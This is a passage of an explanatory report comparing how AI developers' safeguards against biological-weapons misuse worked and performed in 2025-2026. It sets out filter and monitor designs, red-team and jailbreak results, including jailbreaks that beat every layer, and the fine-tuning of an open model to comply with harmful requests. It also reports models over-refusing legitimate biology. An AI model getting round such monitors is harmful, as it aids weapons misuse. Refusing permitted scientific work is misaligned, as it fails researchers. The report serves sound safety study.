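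In May, Anthropic's classifiers, the strongest layer of its safeguards, covered only biological weapons. The method did not require this limit, since Sharma and colleagues had already built a version for chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed the limit only in a footnote to its report, though it said it was considering a wider scope. In its announcement, it described the classifiers as trained on "CBRN-related" examples. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* then presented the new protections as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's refusal training did cover all four.

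OpenAI's real-time system works in two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether a piece of text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model assigns it to one of the three categories and determines whether the user may see it. This saves computing power because most conversations never reach the slower model. The system covers all ChatGPT agent traffic and checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. Checking tool calls is important because an agent might search for or compute something dangerous before it writes a final answer. OpenAI acknowledged that some prohibited material might still appear briefly in the agent's visible working, but did not expect it to be detailed enough to cause harm.

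OpenAI also started its filter with biology, although its High threshold covers chemical threats too. Both companies considered biological weapons the greater danger and used their most expensive protection against them.

When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in July, it extended and strengthened a system it already had. OpenAI had reported in June that early versions of its protections were already running on models such as o3, which it placed below the High threshold. It had used these early versions to improve the software and fix problems in its human review process.

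For Deep Think, Google DeepMind said only that "system-level" interventions prevent answers that would materially assist a CBRN attack. It did not say whether these interventions were classifiers, or what they checked. It also relied on rate limits, which restrict how many requests a user can make in a given time. Rate limits apply to students and attackers alike, but they slow down projects that require many questions, which gives human reviewers more time to notice them. Google did not publish the limits. Companies also use rate limits to control costs, so their presence alone does not show that Google had added a new protection.

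### What changed when GPT-5 reached outside developers

ChatGPT agent was a single product that OpenAI ran itself. GPT-5 was also available through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software. It was the first model OpenAI released through the API while treating it as High capability in biology.

OpenAI kept the same training rules and two-stage filter. It applied the filter to all traffic for gpt-5-thinking, including its "pro" version, and for the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. It also added *safe completions*, its name for training a model to keep its answers within safe limits.

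On the API, a harmful request might come from a developer or from one of that developer's thousands of customers. If OpenAI could see only the developer's account, it would have to either cut off all those customers or let the attacker continue. It therefore introduced a field called `safety_identifier`, which developers can use to mark which user sent each request. The field was optional at first. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend that the developer use the field, and could withdraw access if the developer declined.

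Once OpenAI has flagged a user, it can hold back an answer until its monitor approves it. In other cases it can run the monitor while the model writes and interrupt the answer if necessary. It can also ban one end user without closing the developer's account. It may ask developers for identity or payment details, and restrict or refuse access to those who do not provide them.

Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not keep the model's answers. OpenAI still screens those answers for biological and chemical dangers and can act when it finds any. But without stored answers, its reviewers cannot piece together a project from months of individually unremarkable exchanges. Safety for these customers therefore depends more on catching each dangerous answer as the model produces it.

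### Reviewing conversations and closing accounts

All three companies also review conversations after they happen. This review can use slower and more powerful methods than a real-time filter, which has to be quick and use little compute, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already read. It therefore relies more than the other safeguards on the assumption of a long project, because late detection is useful only if the attacker still needs something from the model.

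Anthropic uses its offline classifiers to estimate how often harmful requests get past the real-time classifiers, find new jailbreaks and count mistaken blocks. Its privacy rules and data retention limits restrict what it can examine. It also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks aimed at its models.

An automated process at Google flags possible misuse, and people then review the flagged conversations. Google DeepMind said these reviewers include CBRN specialists. If they confirm a serious case, Google can limit or disable the account.

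OpenAI likewise combines automated scanning with human reviewers who have expertise in biological threats. It bans people who try to use its models to create a biological threat, and tries to detect when someone it has banned returns or spreads requests over several accounts. It may notify the police in extreme cases. Of the three companies, OpenAI emphasized deterrence the most. It cited the risk of being banned or reported as one reason it considered the remaining danger from undiscovered jailbreaks acceptable.

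Anthropic does not list account closure as a separate ASL-3 measure, although its policy gives escalation to law enforcement as an example of a response to a breach. Its case for ASL-3 depends more on making jailbreaks hard to find and fixing them quickly.

### Finding and repairing weaknesses

None of the companies expected its filters to hold indefinitely, so each planned how to respond to a jailbreak. Anthropic and OpenAI run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000, with larger payments for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. It estimated that a skilled tester would need about 50 hours to find a good one, which makes the top payment worth about $520 an hour. Because a bounty has to compete with what other buyers might pay, Anthropic planned to watch black-market prices and raise its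 payments if necessary.

OpenAI selects participants by invitation and application. They must get through a series of steps with a single jailbreak strategy, which tests whether the strategy is universal. OpenAI also looks for jailbreaks on social media and in its own traffic. A dedicated team tries to reproduce each one and checks whether the existing systems missed it, then changes the filters, the written policy or the model's training.

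Anthropic published more about how quickly it can fix weaknesses in its safeguards. It can often do so in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. One method is to have a language model write many variations of a reported attack and then train a new classifier on them. Training takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, but deploying the classifier can take days. If an attack exposes a more basic flaw, Anthropic expected to need weeks or months to develop a new defence. A repair that takes months would protect much less against the attacker Anthropic had in mind, who might spend only months on the whole project.

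Google DeepMind said its red teams continually test the safeguards against universal and narrower jailbreaks, and that it can deploy updates quickly. It did not give a timetable or mention a bug bounty for Deep Think.

### Exemptions for vetted users

Strict filters can hinder people who study dangerous pathogens to defend against them. Anthropic had an exemption process ready when it released Opus 4. Anthropic reviews each organisation by hand, checking that it is legitimate, protects its information and has followed the company's usage policy. Anthropic can then switch off certain classifier actions for that organisation while still monitoring its use, and switch them back on if it suspects misuse.

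An attacker might exploit an exemption by posing as a legitimate customer or stealing a real customer's access key. Anthropic therefore asked its outside monitoring firms to look for leaked keys, particularly those of exempt organisations.

OpenAI was still building its equivalent in July and August, and by August had named it the Life Science Research Special Access Program. The program would offer a less restricted model that answered dual-use questions in detail but still refused to help with weapons. Until it opened, a vaccine researcher using ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 faced the same limits as anyone else. Google did not describe any exemptions for Deep Think.

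### Protecting the model from theft

All these protections, apart from the model's own training, work only when the company is running the model. If someone stole the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, they could run it on their own computers without filters, monitoring or bans. They could also use it for as long as they liked, which the other safeguards are meant to prevent.

The three companies differed more on security than on any other protection. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, many of them already common at security-conscious companies. An employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also requires extra review for some changes to sensitive code.

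Anthropic considered its limits on outbound data more unusual. Model weights are very large files, so a thief has to move a lot of data out of the company's systems. Copying one terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours at ten megabytes per second, and more than 11 days at one megabyte per second. A low enough limit gives security staff time to notice and block the transfer, even if the thief has already broken into other systems. In May 2025, Anthropic called these controls preliminary and said it expected to lower the limits over time.

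The ASL-3 Standard covers theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some insiders and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not add much to what these attackers could already do.

Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the standard's coverage of its own staff, in what it called a "minor revision" to a footnote. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic's definition of that term includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. These are the employees best placed to steal a model. The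 requirement for a second person's approval still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic no longer had to show that its defences would stop them in order to meet the standard. Anthropic should have explained the change more prominently, given its effect and how close it came to the release.

Google instead used a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which defines five levels of security for model weights. Google's framework requires the second level, SL2, for CBRN Uplift Level 1. SL2 should withstand most professional attackers who are looking for an easy opportunity, but not a determined effort by a well-resourced group. That is closer to Anthropic's description of ASL-2, which defends against "opportunistic" theft, than to ASL-3. Google DeepMind said its security was "already" aligned with SL2, so it did not present stronger weight security as part of its response to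 the Deep Think alert. Google's defences may exceed SL2, but it did not claim so for this model.

OpenAI listed the types of control it uses, including restricted access, limits on outbound data, monitoring and an insider-threat programme. It did not state a security level or say which attackers it expected to stop. It gave nearly the same description in the June announcement and the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether treating a model as High capability led OpenAI to strengthen its protection against theft.

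### Where the companies' protections matched

The table compares the protections as the companies described them at the time of release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Real-time classifiers for biological weapons; refusal training for all CBRN weapons | Mainly biological weapons and high-risk dual-use biology | Help that would materially assist a CBRN attack |
| Products covered | Claude Opus 4, including on partners' platforms; not Claude Sonnet 4 | ChatGPT agent, then gpt-5-thinking and its pro and mini versions, including in the API | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
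| Real-time blocking | Input classifier, and output classifier that can stop an answer midway | Topic classifier, then reasoning monitor | System-level interventions of an unspecified kind, with rate limits |
| Security level | ASL-3: most attackers, but not targeted state attacks or sophisticated insiders | No level stated | RAND SL2 |
| Exemptions | Available at release to vetted organisations | Planned | None described |
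| Detail disclosed | Two reports, one of them redacted, and a research paper on the classifiers | Detailed summaries in two system cards | Short section of a model card |

All three companies built protections into the model and added others around it, reviewed usage afterwards, red-teamed their safeguards and took steps to secure their weights. Each also wrote an internal argument that these measures were sufficient. Google called its argument a safety case, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before the launch. OpenAI gave its Safety Advisory Group a Safeguards Report, and Anthropic's redacted report serves much the same purpose.

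Only Anthropic and OpenAI described bug bounties, a route to exemptions and how their real-time filters worked. Only OpenAI described identity checks for developers and a way to single out a developer's individual users, which it needed because of the API. Anthropic also had to cover other companies' platforms, where it said it applied the same real-time classifiers and access rules, with some technical differences in later monitoring. Only Anthropic listed the kinds of thieves it was and was not trying to stop.

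The similarities are therefore strongest in the protections against misuse by ordinary users, which all three companies justified by assuming a patient attacker. They may not have reached this assumption independently, because Anthropic and OpenAI both consulted SecureBio about their threat models, and Anthropic also drew on an expert workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum. A mistake in the shared advice could have left the same gap in more than one company's defences.

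Outsiders can check much more of Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning than Google DeepMind's. Anthropic published seven ways an attacker might obtain lasting help, including finding a jailbreak, buying one, abusing an exemption and stealing the weights, and explained why it considered each unlikely or well defended. OpenAI also listed the risks it thought remained and its reasons for accepting them. Google DeepMind said its safety case addressed the risks it had identified, but published neither the argument nor the results of the red-teaming behind it.

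## How well the safeguards performed in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic measured how often their safeguards stopped dangerous requests. They published less about how often those safeguards blocked harmless ones, and Google published almost nothing about either.

### Recall, precision and false positives

Suppose a filter checks 1,020 messages, 20 of them dangerous. It flags 16 of the dangerous messages and 30 of the harmless ones. Its *recall* is the share of dangerous messages it catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, here 16 out of 46, or about 35%. The 30 harmless messages it flagged are *false positives*, and they make up 3% of the 1,000 harmless messages.

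Precision depends heavily on how common dangerous messages are. If the same filter checked 20 dangerous messages among 10,000 harmless ones, it would still catch 16 but also flag 300 harmless messages, and its precision would drop to about 5%. A company can usually raise recall by making a filter stricter, but then it blocks more harmless messages.

### OpenAI's three layers

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's three layers separately: the model's training, the topic classifier and the reasoning monitor.

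OpenAI tested the training with prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety who had tried to make the model break its rules. The model alone gave safe answers to 87.9% of these prompts, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, a smaller model that it did not treat as High capability. On a second set, which resembled risky requests from real users, the figures were 96.9% and 90.5%.

The topic classifier had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 on text resembling ordinary traffic. About a quarter of what it passed on was therefore not about biology, but this did little harm because the monitor made the final decision. OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline examples that biology experts had labelled by hand. On these cases, the monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647, which means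 that it missed about one dangerous item in six and that about one in three of its flags was wrong.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a prompt would get past all three layers. Training fails on 12.1% of the experts' prompts. The filters then stop an unsafe answer only if the classifier recognises it as biology *and* the monitor recognises it as dangerous. If the layers fail independently, the share of prompts that get through is

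0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4%. Multiplying the three failure rates together would give less than 0.1%, but that would be a mistake, because the monitor never sees text that the topic classifier has missed.

The 2.4% is not an estimate of the failure rate in real use, because each number behind it comes from a different set of examples. OpenAI chose hard examples for two of the three tests, which makes failures look more common than they would be in ordinary traffic. The filters also check users' messages and the agent's tool calls, which gives more than one chance to catch a dangerous exchange. Assuming that the safeguards fail independently makes failures look less common, because a request that misleads the model may well mislead the filters too. OpenAI's published figures are compatible with any share of the experts' prompts getting through, from none, if the filters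 caught every unsafe answer the model gave, to 12.1%, if they missed them all.

For GPT-5, training alone produced safe answers to 92.1% of the experts' prompts, compared with 82.9% for o3. OpenAI used the same filters as for ChatGPT agent, so it reprinted the July results instead of testing the filters again. With those results, the calculation gives about 1.5%. But the monitor checks a model's answers, and OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to respond to risky requests in a new way. A new test would have shown whether the monitor worked as well on those answers.

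### Attacks by experts and outside testers

Because fixed prompts cannot show what a person would try next after a refusal, OpenAI gave 16 experienced red-teamers a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent with early versions of the filters. They made 179 submissions, 110 of which they considered unsafe and 69 safe but worth reviewing. Sixteen of the 179 (about 9%) exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either made a fix or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. The percentage is not a success rate for attacks, because the red-teamers chose what to submit and OpenAI did not report how many attempts failed.

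Outside and government testers also found weaknesses in early versions, including seven universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven before release. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the agent for 40 hours and found it more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models. FAR.AI also warned that the defences relied heavily on one kind of monitoring, which is another reason to doubt that the layers fail independently.

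OpenAI tested its account bans during the same exercise. It ran two days of the red-teamers' traffic through its enforcement system, which flagged every active red-teamer. Staff then reviewed and banned the accounts. This is a good result against people who ask for dangerous material all day, but someone who asks one careful question a day would be harder to notice.

For GPT-5, OpenAI published more about how much effort the attacks took. The testers included Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

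| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 people with biology PhDs, using the API | about 380 hours | 46 reported jailbreaks, 3 of which gave specific information of practical use for a weapon |
| Gray Swan participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports (0.98%) |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours | no jailbreak that beat every layer and still gave high-quality answers |
| UK AISI | not given | several jailbreaks that beat the model's training, one of which beat every layer |

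OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked all three of the useful answers in the first campaign. OpenAI also reviewed 60 examples from Gray Swan and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. These results suggest that the monitor would have blocked most of the answers that the model's training didn't prevent, and they are more encouraging than the monitor's recall of 0.838 on the hard cases.

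The jailbreak that beat every layer was still "being patched" when OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card, so the company released the model with a known gap. AISI had inside information about the safeguards that an ordinary attacker would lack. OpenAI also argued that anyone developing such a jailbreak would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned. That argument is weaker for someone who copies a finished jailbreak, because its developer would have triggered most of the flags.

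### Anthropic's tests before Opus 4

Anthropic's evidence comes from several versions of its classifiers, and most of the tests with people used versions it never released. In the first of these tests, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

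The researchers then built a more usable version to block chemical-weapons information. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. On real traffic, the classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests. They also increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

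A later public challenge, which used eight questions about chemical weapons, gave a better idea of how long a determined person would need to get past the classifiers. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past them on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

The jailbreaks' answers were also less detailed than an unrestricted model's, scoring about 69% as high on average across the eight questions. Anthropic described the unrestricted model's scores as "consistently much higher", but the jailbreaks scored slightly better on one question. It also acknowledged that testers moved on as soon as they reached a passing score, so they might have obtained more detail by continuing.

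Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran automated tests on the biological classifiers it was considering for release.

| Test | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Known jailbreak techniques applied to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% (93.1% for an earlier system) |
| Material from an internal trial on planning an attack | 100% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 72.3% |
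| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) | 64.6% |

The first two rows measure resistance to jailbreaks, and the other three measure how much relevant biology the classifiers detect. Anthropic did not expect to block everything in the last two tests, because they exclude the most hazardous material.

The jailbreak tests used attacks Anthropic already knew about. To estimate protection against new ones, it divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This suggests that repairs made in response to one attack also protect against others, although both halves came from the same red-teaming campaign and a real attacker's methods might differ more.

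Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice. It divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology into three groups of eight, and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a protected model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. This suggests that a jailbreak can damage a model's answers enough to make them much less useful. But the trial was small and tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned against applying the result to all jailbreaks.

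Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers than those in the public challenge and tuned them to produce fewer false positives. It acknowledged that they might therefore be easier to bypass. At launch, it did not publish their false-refusal rate or how much extra computing they required, saying only that false positives should affect "a narrow range of traffic" and that the extra computing was "moderate".

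### Later results from live traffic

Anthropic published more complete figures in January 2026. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems for blocking CBRN information. The first pairs an input classifier with an output classifier, as Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 did. The second judges each answer together with the request that led to it. The third screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The fourth replaces that first classifier with a *linear probe*, a very small classifier that takes as input the numbers the protected model computes internally as it writes.

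| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found per million red-teaming queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The chemical-weapons version added 23.7% to running costs. If the first system cost about as much to run, the fourth would add less than 1%, and a company would have much less reason to switch its safeguards off to save money.

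The evidence of greater resistance is weaker. Red-teamers found only one serious weakness in the fourth system in about 198,000 queries. A weakness counted as serious if an attack using it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. If the fourth system were no better than the first, red-teamers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions in the third or fourth system, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third, with considerable effort and automated tools.

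The first system's results are less reassuring about the 2025 safeguards. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in it, four of which could be exploited on all eight questions. They reported that those four took an average of 27 hours to find, about half the average in the public challenge.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues ran the classifiers as a "shadow deployment", in which a new system processes live traffic without controlling what users receive, so 0.05% is the share of requests it would have refused. They compared this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported. The improvement looks smaller in the table above, where the older design refused 0.073%.

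### Google's lack of published results

Google DeepMind said its measures for Deep Think made it "substantially harder" to extract harmful information and that it had red-teamed them against jailbreaks. It did not publish a blocking rate, the hours spent red-teaming or the number of weaknesses it found. Its safety case may contain these figures, but outsiders cannot compare how well Google's protections work with how well the other two companies' do.

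Google's closest measure of false refusals was a general test of how well the model follows instructions while remaining safe. Deep Think scored 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google said the model sometimes refused harmless requests. The test was not specific to biology, so it does not show whether the new CBRN protections were responsible.

### When safeguards block legitimate biology

An average refusal rate over all traffic can understate how often biologists are mistakenly refused. If one request in 200 concerned advanced biology and every mistaken refusal fell on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing one in ten of them. The companies did not publish a refusal rate for working biologists, but several of their tests suggest that it would be well above the average.

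Anthropic's classifiers blocked 72.3% of VCT questions, although a vaccine researcher could ask many of the same questions. In the experiment on repairing weaknesses, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged 17.9% of a set of graduate-level biology questions before retraining and 21.5% afterwards. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could probably reverse the increase. In the 2026 work, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but did not say by how much.

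OpenAI's red-teamers reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent seemed too cautious about safe biology. OpenAI had chosen high recall over precision and acknowledged that its safeguards would "sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses of the product". The monitor's precision of 0.647 in the test does not measure how often this happened in practice. Dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary traffic, which would lower precision, but most harmless requests are also easier to recognise, which would raise it.

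Exemptions for vetted users reduce the burden on established institutions. They are less useful to a student or small laboratory with no existing relationship with the company, because Anthropic's process required one.

### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI made the stronger claim, stating in the ChatGPT agent system card that with its safeguards in place "users cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had studied. It also acknowledged there that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered this risk small enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, people who look for them may be banned, and the company expected to learn of public ones and fix them quickly.

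Critics of the release thought the published tests showed only that the layers were moderately robust. OpenAI had patched the jailbreaks its testers found, so outsiders could not tell how hard it would be to find another. The critics also doubted that bans would stop a determined person, who could open another account. OpenAI said it had measures against this, but did not publish how well they worked. It also cited its novice quizzes as evidence that people could not gather dangerous help piece by piece, although the quizzes could not rule out a moderate benefit.

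The GPT-5 results partly address this criticism because they include the hours and attempts testers needed. In about 380 hours, 19 biologists obtained three answers of practical use for a weapon, and OpenAI said the monitor would have blocked those too. But every new release or repair changes the system, so the companies have to keep repeating these measurements.

Anthropic set itself the less demanding standard of putting "significant obstacles" in the most likely routes to harm, and argued that nobody could reliably quantify the risk. The public challenge provides fairly good evidence that its safeguards met this standard. Universal jailbreaks for most models were already easy to find online, whereas the four successful participants needed at least 33 hours.

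Fifty hours is not much for an attacker who has up to a year, but the people who succeeded were skilled and had an automatic grader to check whether their answers were good enough. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. A novice would have no grader and might not recognise a wrong answer. The greater danger is that a skilled person finds a jailbreak and publishes it, which is why so much of Anthropic's case depends on fixing jailbreaks quickly.

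Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published what test result would have made it delay a release. OpenAI required its topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content, but gave no minimum for the system as a whole. Anthropic's nearest equivalent was its expectation that an effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Outsiders could check that expectation if Anthropic published a record of when such jailbreaks appeared and how long each lasted.

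## What other developers and later releases did

If a common minimum for biological safeguards emerged in the summer of 2025, other developers with comparable models would be expected to adopt similar protections. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would also be expected to keep theirs on later models, even when the evidence of danger weakened. The record since then supports this fairly well for developers that run their own models, but hardly at all for those that publish model weights.

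### xAI added filters without declaring a threshold

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, about a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. At first it published no safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted on 17 July. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, filled part of the gap. xAI had tested the model with its safeguards removed, and described its expert-level biology as the "area of highest concern". The API version scored 60% on text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and the version on xAI's website scored 71%. On BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the two versions scored 47% and 44%, compared with 38.4% for human experts.

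The virology scores are less precise than they look. xAI compared them with the expert average of 22.1%, but the questions the experts answered often included images. SecureBio measured Grok 4 at 45.8% on text-only questions, and xAI later gave the model's score as 55%. All of these scores are still far above the expert average.

xAI responded with "narrow, topically-focused filters" on all its products. The filters reject requests for detailed information or substantial help with the steps xAI considers critical to making a biological weapon. It added similar filters for chemical weapons, which Anthropic's new classifiers had not covered in May. It did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities, because it considered the existing controls on information and materials strong.

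xAI therefore adopted one of the summer's main safeguards without the reasoning that accompanied it elsewhere. It did not declare that Grok 4 had reached a capability threshold, or that it could not exclude this. It wrote that a high score shows greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk", and concluded that Grok 4 with its safeguards presented a low risk overall.

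xAI also published much less evidence. It reported no expert panel or trial with participants, and its refusal tests grouped many kinds of crime together. Grok 4 answered at most about 1% of the harmful requests in those tests, even with jailbreaks, but prepared jailbreaks test a model less thoroughly than a person who keeps changing approach. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised xAI for not explaining what its filters were or how well they worked. The post made similar criticisms of Google DeepMind, and rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence as decent but short of a full safety case.

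xAI kept the filters on its later models, including a weaker one. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives that cheaper model 54.5% on the VCT and 39.0% on BioLP-Bench, barely above the experts. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, also lists input filters for biological and chemical weapons. In this respect xAI went further than Anthropic had in May, when it left Claude Sonnet 4 outside its new protections.

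xAI's filters developed slowly. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, still called them "initial mitigations". It said they refused almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge but gave no figure for disguised requests, and xAI was still exploring real-time monitoring. Grok 4.20's biology scores were mostly close to Grok 4's, but its score rose from 29% to 66% for reading scientific figures and from 45% to 67% on genetic cloning problems. xAI wrote that the model was still worse than humans at cloning problems, but its table gives the human score as 60%.

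By September 2026 xAI had a fuller system. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) described refusal training for Grok 4.6, filters that reject requests before they reach the model, and monitoring of individual sessions and users. It also reported a test by LatchBio, a biology software company. The test mixed routine biological work with 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. xAI said no other model LatchBio tested had scored above 50% on both measures.

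### Open-weight models from Meta and Chinese developers

Publishing a model's weights removes most safeguards, as theft of the weights would, because anyone with the weights can run the model without those safeguards and train it to stop refusing. The developer can still remove hazardous material from the training data beforehand, or decide not to publish the weights.

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 but no new flagship language model between late May and early August, so its conduct that summer is weak evidence either way. Chinese developers did release strong open-weight models in those months. DeepSeek updated its R1 model in May, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 followed in July. None of these developers announced anything like the ASL-3 Standard or OpenAI's High safeguards, which would have done little for models whose weights anyone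 could download.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave failing grades to two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The Institute, a non-profit, cautioned that its grades partly reflect how far companies regulate themselves and share information, which Chinese firms are less used to doing. It added that China relied less on self-regulation because it already regulated advanced AI. The grades cover safety practice in general, so they are weak evidence of how much the companies' models would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI published better evidence when it tested several of these models as comparisons for its own open-weight release.

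### Why OpenAI did not apply its High safeguards to gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, nineteen days after ChatGPT agent and two days before GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not add protections or withdraw access after publication. The company tested the larger model as released and found it below the indicative thresholds for High capability.

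Attackers could modify gpt-oss, so OpenAI also tested what they might achieve by doing so. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in biology with a web browser, and did not release them. Outside experts commented on the method, and OpenAI published lists of the recommendations it had and had not adopted.

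The modified model scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that one it was one point ahead. It fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It averaged about the same score as o3 across four SecureBio tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model had not reached High capability.

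Wallace and colleagues also examined how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss. On SecureBio's tests, the modified gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out too late for SecureBio to include them. The researchers underestimated what an attacker could get from the rival models because they had not modified those models in the same way. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

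OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Such measures still work after a model is published, which makes them attractive for open models. But halving the datasets had little measurable effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving them.

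OpenAI treated gpt-oss and GPT-5 differently, although the modified gpt-oss and gpt-5-thinking both performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI had placed o3 below the High threshold, so its finding that gpt-oss also fell below it was consistent with that earlier judgement. It gave GPT-5 the safeguards anyway, mainly to prepare for stronger successors. This precaution was relatively easy to take for GPT-5 because OpenAI already had the filters running, whereas for gpt-oss it would have meant keeping the weights private.

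OpenAI could do little once it had published the weights of gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how much the model added to existing technology. This is reasonable for a single release, because an attacker who can already download a similar model gains little from another. However, OpenAI had argued in July that a series of small increases can carry a model over a threshold. If each open-weight developer compares its release only with the best model already available, their models could eventually cross the threshold without any one release appearing to add much. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with its High threshold, which addresses the problem for its own model but not for developers that make no such comparison.

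### How the three companies' practice changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released many models after 7 August 2025. The table lists those that best show how the companies' treatment of biological risk developed.

| Date | Model | Biological status | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | treated as requiring ASL-3 | ASL-3 Standard |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | treated as not requiring ASL-3 | ASL-2 Standard |
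| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | CCL not reached, below the revised alert threshold | mitigations kept as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CCL not reached, below the alert threshold | mitigations kept |
| August 2026 | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | treated as High | same as for the earlier GPT-5.6 models |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | treated as reaching CB-1 | Anthropic's protections for CB-1 models |

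### Google reached a conclusion and kept the safeguards

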